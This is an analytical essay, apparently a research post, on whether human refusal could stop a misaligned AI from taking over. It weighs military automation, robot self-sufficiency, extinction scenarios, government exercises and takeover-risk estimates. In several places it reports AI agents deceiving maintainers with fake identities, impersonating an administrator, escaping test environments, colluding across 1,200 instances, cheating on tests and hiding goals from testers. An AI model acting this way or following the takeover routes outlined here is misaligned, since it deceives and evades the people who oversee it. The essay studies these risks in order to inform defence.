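The refusals that stopped the coups in Moscow and Seoul look like fragile protection against a coup carried out with AI. In both cities, the leaders needed to take one building within a few hours, and a few obedient machines could have replaced the people who refused. A general strike like the one Kapp faced would remain an obstacle for much longer, because a usurper would have to automate a large part of the economy before it stopped mattering. Until then, the people who fuel and repair the machines could also refuse to work.

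But a successful opening changes what the remaining people do. Had special forces cleared the Korean Assembly by midnight, officers elsewhere would have woken up to a president who seemed to be winning, and Singh's interviews suggest that many would have obeyed him. Granovetter's thresholds show that one more participant might be enough to restart a stalled crowd. In his example, one person acts and everybody else waits for at least two. If a machine that acts on command joins, the people who were waiting for two act as well, followed by all the rest. But if a machine that reliably refused unlawful orders replaced the second person in a crowd where everybody would otherwise have acted, the coup would stop after the first person.

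Suppose a plot succeeds only if all five of its units obey, and each human unit has a 70% chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, the plot has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of success. Replacing some of the human units with machines that always obey changes the odds as follows.

| Units replaced by obedient machines | Success if humans decide independently | Success if humans all decide alike |
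|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 70% |
| 1 | 24% | 70% |
| 2 | 34% | 70% |
| 3 | 49% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Singh's theory implies that real units fall between the two columns, since officers watch one another. If units act almost as one, automating most of the force helps the plotter little. Every replacement helps if they decide separately, and each helps more than the one before. In both columns, the plotter gains most by replacing the last unit that could refuse.

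## Could a misaligned AI win without human cooperation?

Soldiers, clerks and other workers can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate, because the plotters need them. A misaligned AI that controlled enough machines might not need anyone, and people's resolve would then matter only if they still had the means to act on it. But the AI would need drones, weapons and electricity, and for now people do most of the work of launching the drones, building the weapons and keeping the power on.

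### Taking over an army, building one or talking one down

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that an AI would find military power much harder to seize than most scenarios suggest. Steckler, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, has commanded a company in US Army aviation. He thinks an AI would have to take over armies' existing weapons, build its own, get armies to stand down, or combine these.

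People operate most of the existing weapons that an AI might try to take over. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is offline and under lock and key. As one of hundreds of company commanders, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could disable virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

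The army would first have to replace most of this equipment with machines an AI could control, and armies change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the army took 12 years to change its fitness test. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, including culture, bureaucracy, industrial capacity and testing. Some obstacles are technical. The best models for recognising objects perform about 30% worse on the small computers that drones can carry than in the lab, and US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

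To build its own arsenal, an AI would need automated factories or many human helpers. Steckler doubts that even the United States could mass-produce autonomous drones quickly in a major war, because it would have to replace Chinese parts for which nobody yet makes substitutes. An AI might be willing to use the Chinese parts, but it would still have to get them from someone and hide their purpose.

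An AI might instead threaten or trick leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. Or it might gain control of something so dangerous that nobody would dare to fight back, such as America's nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders are extremely unlikely to let a machine decide whether to launch. An AI that forged an order, as U3 does in Clymer's story, wouldn't need that authority. But an order to stand down works only if soldiers obey it, so an AI that relied on one would still need human cooperation.

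Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but his case rests on how many it would have to overcome. If a plan had four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan would work only 6.25% of the time. But that calculation assumes the steps are independent, and an AI capable enough to manage the first is more likely to manage the second. If success at the first step guaranteed the rest, the plan would work half the time. An AI with three independent plans, each with a 6.25% chance of success, would also have about an 18% chance that at least one worked.

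Offline weapons also protect people less than you might expect from their numbers, because a tank that needs a crew is useless without one. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AIs kill the crews, so they never have to hack the tanks. Steckler's figures are therefore better evidence against a robot mutiny in the next few years than against an attack on people themselves.

### Armies that hand over control themselves

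In August 2026, two months before Steckler's essay, Khursheed and Turner argued in the LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* that militaries are themselves handing such systems over to AI. An AI that an army has already put in charge of its weapons does not need to break in. Steckler cites the post as a summary of the view he rejects. Much of the dispute is about how far the handover has gone and how fast it will continue.

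AI already does much of the work of finding military targets. Steckler's Carnegie paper cites a US intelligence official who said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000, or about three and a half a minute around the clock. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. Even if a person approves every strike, they may have little time at that pace to find a reason to refuse.

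Faster targeting did not make Iran give in. Steckler writes that it brought no strategic success, and Arquilla also judges that AI-aided air power failed there in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026). But AI was helping people choose targets, so the war is weak evidence about what an AI in command could do.

Militaries have been slower to give AI control of the weapons themselves. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that some autonomous weapons have already seen combat. Its example is the Lancet, a drone that Russia has used widely in Ukraine and that reportedly finds its own targets. Steckler replies that most drones in Ukraine are only as effective as their pilots, and that each still needs at least one pilot. The military analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI makes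 up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

Still, armies have strong reasons to go further. According to Steckler's Carnegie paper, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. A drone that makes its own decisions also has no radio link for the enemy to jam.

The Pentagon has said openly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in a January 2026 strategy quoted in *Off Target* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS warns that a misaligned system may pass its tests because its wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour in them. War is full of unfamiliar situations, where that goal is more likely to produce the wrong behaviour. Commanders will also want to give better systems more access, since an AI that plans operations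 is more useful if it can send orders.

Soldiers may not get another chance to object once AI systems arrive. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that a system's design largely determines how well people can oversee it, and recommends that Congress require checks before the military signs a contract. A procurement officer who refuses to buy a system that nobody can inspect may do more to prevent a takeover than a soldier who later refuses to follow it.

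How armies organise their robots matters too. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute has criticised plans for a single US command over robotic systems, Common Dreams reports, writing that such a command could make the robots less responsive to the commanders who need them. Spreading control among many units would also give a misaligned AI more commanders to deceive, though this would offer much less protection if every unit ran the same model.

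Steckler's forecast of slow adoption depends partly on peace. He expects that a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of the barriers, though perhaps too late to help the United States. An AI that could provoke such a war, as U3 does, might persuade its enemies to arm it. War is a real possibility. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, criticises the technology industry for inventing doomsdays while neglecting an actual crisis between nuclear powers.

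### Could an AI keep itself running?

An AI that defeated every army would still lose if its computers then stopped working. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it has the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without human labour. If a plague killed every human, such an AI could repair its own machines and carry on.

Today's AI would not last long without human cooperation. It needs constant electricity, and power stations need fuel and staff. People also have to replace cooling systems and cables when they break. Chips last for years, so an AI could survive for a while without new ones, but chip plants are among the hardest things to run without people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* calls them the main difficulty and guesses that an AI controlling one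 country might need about a year to build what it required. To replace people entirely, its robot economy would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy. People would probably notice an economy that large and could attack it before it was finished.

An AI might not need to be fully self-sufficient when it attacked. Suppose it has a million robots. Each year a quarter of its robots wear out, and without people it can build only enough to replace a tenth of its stock, so the stock shrinks by 15% a year. If it needs 300,000 robots to keep its power stations and data centres running, it has a little over seven years to learn to build them faster than they wear out. If it starts with 400,000, it has less than two. So even if people couldn't prevent an attack, they could make it much riskier for the AI by keeping its stocks small or destroying part of them.

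A reader's comment at Understanding AI quotes a familiar sceptical argument that few if any robots are agile enough to fix overhead power lines or underground cables. Robots are improving, though. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that an American company filmed in May "gingerly" loading a mortar. Carmakers have also begun trying out humanoid robots in their factories.

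A robot that can load a mortar for a camera or move parts around a factory is still far from able to run a power grid. If a repair took 20 steps and a robot got each one right 95% of the time, it would finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time. A robot that could detect and correct its mistakes would do much better. But repairing a power line after a storm is also far less predictable than working in a car factory.

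For ordinary commercial reasons, people may build the robots a misaligned AI would need. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Widespread household and factory robots would give a misaligned AI much of the workforce it lacks today.

Until then, an AI could keep some people alive to work for it. But it would again depend on threats or bribes, and its workers could strike, sabotage machines or do their jobs badly.

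### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025 a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could succeed. The researchers hypothesized that no scenario could conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

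Vermeer explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and widely scattered. Disease is a more serious threat. An illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. An AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly producing huge amounts of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide.

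In each case, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. The team concluded that the AI would fail if it lacked any of these. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

The fourth requirement is a serious obstacle today. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if a disease killed enough people (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have good reason not to start such an attack too early. That wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care about surviving, or one that wrongly believed it was ready.

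An AI could also take over the world even if some humans survived. If 99.99% of people died, a town of 50,000 would have five left. The survivors might have descendants, but they could hardly stop a self-sufficient AI from running the world.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that won control this way could kill the survivors whenever it liked.

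The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was. The Netherlands fought for several days and lost more than 2,000 soldiers before surrendering. Its government continued the war from London, and the occupation ended after five years. More importantly, the Germans won by threatening to bomb more cities, and Dutch commanders could have refused to yield. The objection shows that an AI might take over without killing everyone, but if it relied on threats, human resolve would matter again.

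### What if the defenders have AI too?

Vitalik Buterin objects that in AI 2027, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In *My response to AI 2027*, he points out that people in the scenario have cured cancer by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect new diseases.

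Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by one and a half. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so each case would lead to one more at most, and an outbreak couldn't keep growing. His numbers are rough guesses, and an engineered disease could spread more easily than measles. He also expects software developers with good AI to find most security flaws before attackers do, and thinks politicians and officials could use their own AI to spot manipulation.

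Buterin doesn't expect these defences to produce a clean victory, but he argues that they could deter an AI that already had a lot of power if it thought it was likely to fail even partly. The defences would fail if the attacker controlled every local police force or military, could hack every country's defences at once, or controlled information so completely that nobody tried to defend themselves.

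Daniel Kokotajlo replies that humanity has no AI it can trust in this ending, which matters for all these conditions. If the AI that installs the sensors shares the attacker's goals, it can make them miss the attack. Buying AI from several companies would help only if at least one of them had built an aligned system. If all the systems were misaligned, they might agree to overthrow humanity and share the rewards.

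A conspiracy among AIs could also fall apart. Any one of them might gain by exposing the others, and people, unlike the conspirators, could offer it a legally enforceable reward. But people would have to believe the informer, and they might struggle to judge a dispute between systems much cleverer than they are.

An attacker might also subvert a defensive AI that started out loyal, or spread faster than the defenders could follow. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior advisers to the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought current capabilities would be inadequate. Some discussion suggested an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread through so many systems.

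A country whose defences stopped a surprise attack might still lose the war that followed. For example, it could make its power grid impossible to hack and still be defeated by a huge robot army. Buterin's argument is most convincing when no AI is far ahead and the defenders' systems are independent of the attacker's. AI 2027 describes a world in which neither condition still holds.

### What people can withhold at each stage

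Before large-scale automation, people can deny an AI almost everything it needs to win. Crews can decline to launch drones, and grid operators can disconnect data centres. An AI could still kill enormous numbers of people, but it would risk destroying the industry it depends on. A patient AI would therefore hide its goals and make itself useful, giving people little reason to refuse it anything.

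A misaligned AI would at first depend on most of the workforce, but as automation advances it may need only technicians in a few industries, such as power, chipmaking and robot repair. These technicians could stop it with a much smaller strike than the one that defeated the Kapp Putsch, but the AI would also find it easier to threaten or bribe such a small group. If it could run a 1,000-worker plant with only 50 people, a strike by 900 wouldn't be enough, because 100 would still be working. People who weren't on strike could still attack its unfinished factories or refuse to connect it to weapons. Each delay would leave the AI with fewer robots if it had to act early.

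Once machines can maintain and defend themselves, people can no longer hurt the AI by refusing to work. To stop it, they would need either another AI that would help them or a way to destroy its machines. Offline weapons like those Steckler once commanded might still do some damage, if governments hadn't scrapped them when they bought the robots.

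## Would people recognise the threat and act in time?

People can withhold labour, electricity and repairs from a misaligned AI only while it still needs them, so they would have to recognise the danger early. In Berlin, Algiers, Moscow and Seoul, people knew within hours who was trying to take power and which orders they could refuse. In a crisis involving AI, it might not be obvious who or what was responsible, or when to act.

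### Who is to blame?

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said that after a takeover, Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping the AI systems in charge than a private citizen has of stopping the US military (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

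*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on an expert's second lecture, in which he explained why governments might fail to stop AI systems while they still could. An AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies, or turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government then took drastic steps to shut AI down, the AI could create confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people wouldn't know whether AI was causing the trouble, or whether a government or the technology companies were abusing it.

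The Tlaxcalans knew they were fighting for Cortés, but people helping an AI might believe they were defending an election or protecting their employer from an illegal seizure. Their stubbornness would then help the AI. A state governor who stopped federal troops from disconnecting a data centre might compare himself to the officers who refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991.

An order to shut down a network could be a last defence against a rogue AI or the start of a power grab, so someone who doubts the order might be right. A president planning a power grab would have good reason to claim that a rogue AI had left him no choice, so telling people to trust the government in an emergency would make an AI-enabled power grab easier.

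Suppose the governor thinks there is a probability q that an AI is behind the crisis. If it is, helping with the shutdown gains B. If it isn't, helping costs C. He should help if

qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(B + C).

If B is 100 and C is 50, he needs to be more than one-third sure that an AI is to blame before he will help. If he thinks an AI, the government and a company are equally likely to be responsible, he is exactly at the threshold, so the AI can keep him from helping by adding a little doubt, without convincing him that it is innocent.

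Christiano's real example is much smaller. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Christiano's account of the agent treating the human in its way as an obstacle to get past with lies and invented supporters. AISI's report, quoted in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), says the agent used several fake identities to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

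So an AI can already invent human allies. But this one was trying to win over a single project, someone challenged it, and AISI received a security alert when it used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Turning a country against its government would take far more than a few false accounts. Christiano's argument plausibly describes what a much more capable AI could do, but the incident supports only the first step of that argument.

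Christiano also expects people to have little time to sort out the confusion. He thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that tests may give little warning because AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. He told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

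### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of the world without any AI plotting against them. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people, it argues, because none of them can run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. People use their influence openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence without doing anything, because a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to avoid mistreating too many of them. That influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

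Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually erode human resistance. If AI does a job better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human judgement loses business to one that doesn't, and armies and ministries face similar pressure from foreign rivals. They also expect wages to shrink as a share of income and governments to rely on taxes from AI companies' profits. Governments would then have less need of their citizens' consent, much like some states that rely on oil revenue.

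Using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody a generous income. People can still buy what they want, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion, which makes the next correction harder.

A gradual loss of influence gives people very little to refuse, because no AI issues an ultimatum and each system may be doing exactly what its owner asked. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Their strongest reason to rebel would come later, if AI outbid them for land and energy and they could no longer afford necessities. By then, automated police and AI surveillance might stop protests before they began.

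None of this is an AI takeover by itself, but a misaligned AI that appeared late in the process would have much less left to do to take over.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. That assumption leaves out much of what stubborn people might do. A process that takes years would span several elections, and millions of people who lost their jobs would notice. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that noticing isn't enough, because whoever holds back is displaced by someone who doesn't. People would have to restrain all the main competitors at once.

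Their case consists of mechanisms rather than measurements. They propose tracking figures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. Without such figures, it is hard to say how far the process has gone or whether anyone has slowed it.

### Handing over the keys

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a related argument about an AI that does have goals incompatible with human survival. It holds that such a system wouldn't need to seize control, because people would hand it over "willingly and enthusiastically". MIRI's main aim is to persuade humanity to stop building more powerful AI.

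People connect the best available AI to whatever it improves. In 2016, Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. People soon get used to savings like that and don't want to give them up. So by the time an AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will probably be running much of the economy already.

Competition also weakens human supervision. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it. The other trades immediately and makes far more money if the AI really is better than human traders. Firms that keep people in charge therefore tend to lose to firms that don't.

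The essay accepts that people could still physically switch everything off, but calls this a "fabricated option" because it would require quick agreement among governments and parties that don't trust one another. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that even this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a minute of voluntary dimming.

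Reliance on AI also makes a mistaken shutdown more harmful. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and 100 without it, removing the AI means 100 more deaths a week. In the governor's calculation, C rises each time the AI improves. If C grew from 50 to 300 while B stayed at 100, he would have to be more than 75% sure that an AI was to blame, up from 33%. B would probably rise too, since a more capable AI is also more dangerous, but the losses from a shutdown are easier to see than the harm it would prevent.

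Edison's tribute is a weak precedent, as the essay partly admits, because nobody's survival depended on the tribute. Governments have stopped things that people relied on when the reason was good enough. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic controllers brought more than 4,000 aircraft down within hours of the first attack. In the spring of 2020, many governments closed schools, borders and businesses within weeks, although nobody could see the virus. Both decisions followed deaths that everybody knew about, and the aviation authority didn't need anyone else's agreement. Opposition to the lockdowns still formed quickly. People will apparently accept enormous disruption once the danger is plain, so a patient AI would try to hide the danger.

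### How officials behaved in exercises

Nobody has seen a real government deal with a rogue AI on a large scale, but RAND has simulated it with human players. Smith and colleagues ran the "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months from the spring of 2025, with a total of 50 players in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. Only one of the four groups was made up entirely of officials. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

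In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. All four groups discussed who was behind it, because their response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
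| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads | Essential partner |

The players thought these responses ruled one another out. A government that mobilised against China would struggle to get China's help against an AI a week later. This supports Christiano's point about blame and suggests an AI would gain more from framing a foreign rival than from staying completely hidden. But the players identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

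In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that rogue AI agents were responsible and were taking control of factories. All four groups looked for ways to strike back. Smith and colleagues do not mention anyone proposing to give in, but the agents never communicated or made a demand, so the players had no terms to consider. The players asked for a better understanding of what such an AI might want.

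Two groups of players discussed what ordinary people should do, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought the government might call on civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Even a determined population could get no useful instructions from its leaders.

The exercise can show which questions experienced people ask first and which answers they lack, but not how they would behave in danger, since the players risked nothing by being bold. It also makes identifying the culprit, one of the hardest problems, easier than it might be, because the organisers tell everybody who it is after a week. A real AI might avoid being identified for months.

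European officials had trouble even with a more familiar kind of attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Players spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis instead of responding to them, and they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Their government had also funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. FlowGPT wasn't misaligned and had no plan to deceive the players. If it had, relying on the developer would have been even more dangerous, because the developer might have been deceived too.

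### What governments, companies and voters did in 2026

The US government moved much faster in June 2026 than the players in these exercises. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a Tuesday, and that Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched them off for everybody the same night. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the ban applied even to citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company couldn't easily sort its users by nationality.

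This partly answers MIRI's essay, which says it isn't at all clear what would happen if a president ordered every AI lab to shut down. One department stopped two of the world's most powerful models within hours, using powers it already had, and the company obeyed. But the models were three days old, so hardly anybody depended on them yet. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't remove it from the developer's computers, where a misaligned AI might do the most harm.

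The US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after officials had reportedly found ways to bypass their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), not that an AI had gone rogue. The government lifted the controls in less than three weeks, leaving what Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) calls a "fragile truce". The episode is good evidence that a government can act quickly against a company when it fears a foreign enemy, but much weaker evidence of what the same government would do if the company's model were the enemy and switching it off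 seemed to help China.

OpenAI's pause that autumn had more to do with losing control of AI. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It interrupted some of its most valuable work before the problem became a disaster, which people in AI 2027 fail to do. But the pause lasted only eleven days and OpenAI chose when to end it, so it doesn't show whether the company would have kept that work on hold for a year while competitors overtook it.

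On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, so a company can evidently hold back without one. But smaller experiments continued, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

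On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The results show that ordinary people can organise against a rich industry and beat it when they think it is harming them.

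However, they were mostly trying to protect their electricity bills, water and air, not human control of the world. Towns that hold such a vote also probably have opponents who have already organised, so the results don't measure opinion in the average town. A developer that loses in one place can look for a more welcoming one, as an AI seeking allies could look for a more willing government.

Votes against data centres are easy to count, but voters give up little by casting them, and a leading company gives up only slightly more by pausing briefly. This doesn't show how the same voters and executives would act if refusing meant losing their power supply, their company or their lives. A voter who rejects a data centre might still obey an AI that threatened her children. Low-risk resistance can still help, because if enough places restrict what AI can reach before it is dangerous, and the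 restrictions last, people may never have to take greater risks.

### Late warnings, reliance and resignation

People outside AI companies can resist only what they hear about, and they sometimes hear late. By September 2026, according to Moody, AI agents had escaped their test environments and done things nobody had authorised in three major incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents turned an old German-language wiki into a message board where they helped one another with their tasks. On 26 May they began making edits under an administrator's name, using tricks such as replacing a letter in the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The public learned of this in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known for many months.

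Even specialists can badly misjudge an incident, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few escaped agents. METR found that 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

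Cotra had also wrongly thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test, when they had worked out a more general way to cheat on it. METR published its findings in late August, about six weeks after the attack. RAND's players received their answer after one week, sooner than METR published, even though the agents METR studied had left a long written record and weren't trying to start a war.

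Even then, people who accepted the same facts described them differently. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating she had seen six months earlier to a full takeover. Moody objects to saying that agents go "rogue", because it makes software sound human and obscures important issues. A future government would face that argument in the middle of an emergency. Still, the warning did get out, though secrecy delayed it. Outsiders eventually discovered a great deal, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work.

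Reliance on AI is growing, but it is still lower than MIRI's essay might suggest. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Most of these employees could presumably manage without it tomorrow. The survey doesn't measure how much hospitals, banks or power grids rely on AI, and a nurse who never uses a chatbot may work in a hospital whose records and staffing depend on it. Institutional reliance of that kind would discourage a shutdown more than employees' own use would.

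Some of the people best placed to slow AI down may have stopped trying. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a developer at a big AI lab who casually told her that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and that an AI would end up ruling humanity. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to his greatest fear, that everybody would die. Teslo writes that this view isn't unusual in San Francisco, where many people regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. A few would accept human extinction if something better replaced us. She doesn't think that last view is common, but an AI looking for allies could start with the people who hold it.

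Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks, and she reports conversations rather than a survey. People who enjoy discussing the end of the world may be easier to meet than people who don't. Their dinner conversation may also be a poor predictor of what they would do if they found evidence that a particular model was working against them. Her essay can show that some people building AI feel this resignation, but not how common it is or whether it would last in a crisis.

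If resignation is common among AI developers, it matters more than resignation among the general public, because developers could still refuse to build the next system and no AI has threatened them. Christiano told his Toronto audience that developers continue because they believe somebody else will if they don't. Afghan soldiers made a similar calculation in 2021 when they expected the next garrison to go home. An engineer who quits alone changes very little, so she may keep working even if she and most of her colleagues would gladly stop together.

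## How much should resistance change estimates of takeover risk?

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover has to guess whether people like that engineer would refuse, even if they report only a single percentage. Carlsmith gave each of the six premises in his argument its own probability, so readers can see roughly what he expected people to do.

### Where resistance enters Carlsmith's estimate

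Each probability below assumes that the premises above it hold, and all of them concern the years up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms experts | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
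| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each premise gives a takeover risk of about 5%. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Resistance first matters a great deal at the trillion-dollar premise. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the damage never reaches a trillion dollars, partly because he expects "warning shots", in which people catch weaker systems misbehaving. But he doubts that warnings will be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects. More capable systems can also better predict what people would catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. And some developers may ignore the warnings,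 as countries kept burning fossil fuels after scientists had begun to agree about climate change.

Open resistance matters most for the next premise. Carlsmith sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the disempowerment of humanity. After a frightening failure, governments might ban whole classes of AI systems, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power.

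Carlsmith's 40% therefore already allows for a good deal of resistance. Halving it would lower the total to about 2.6%, while raising it to 100%, as if nobody could ever stop such an AI, would give about 13%. Finland's resistance in 1939 is a reason to halve it only if you also think Carlsmith expected too little resistance. Otherwise you would be counting the same resistance twice.

The probabilities also affect one another. If AIs expect resistance, they will make fewer weak attempts, and the remaining attempts will be more likely to succeed, as with coup plotters who wait for a good moment. Suppose resistance cut the chance of a trillion dollars of damage from 65% to 40%, but raised the chance that such an attempt succeeds from 40% to 50%. The overall risk would fall only from about 5% to 4%.

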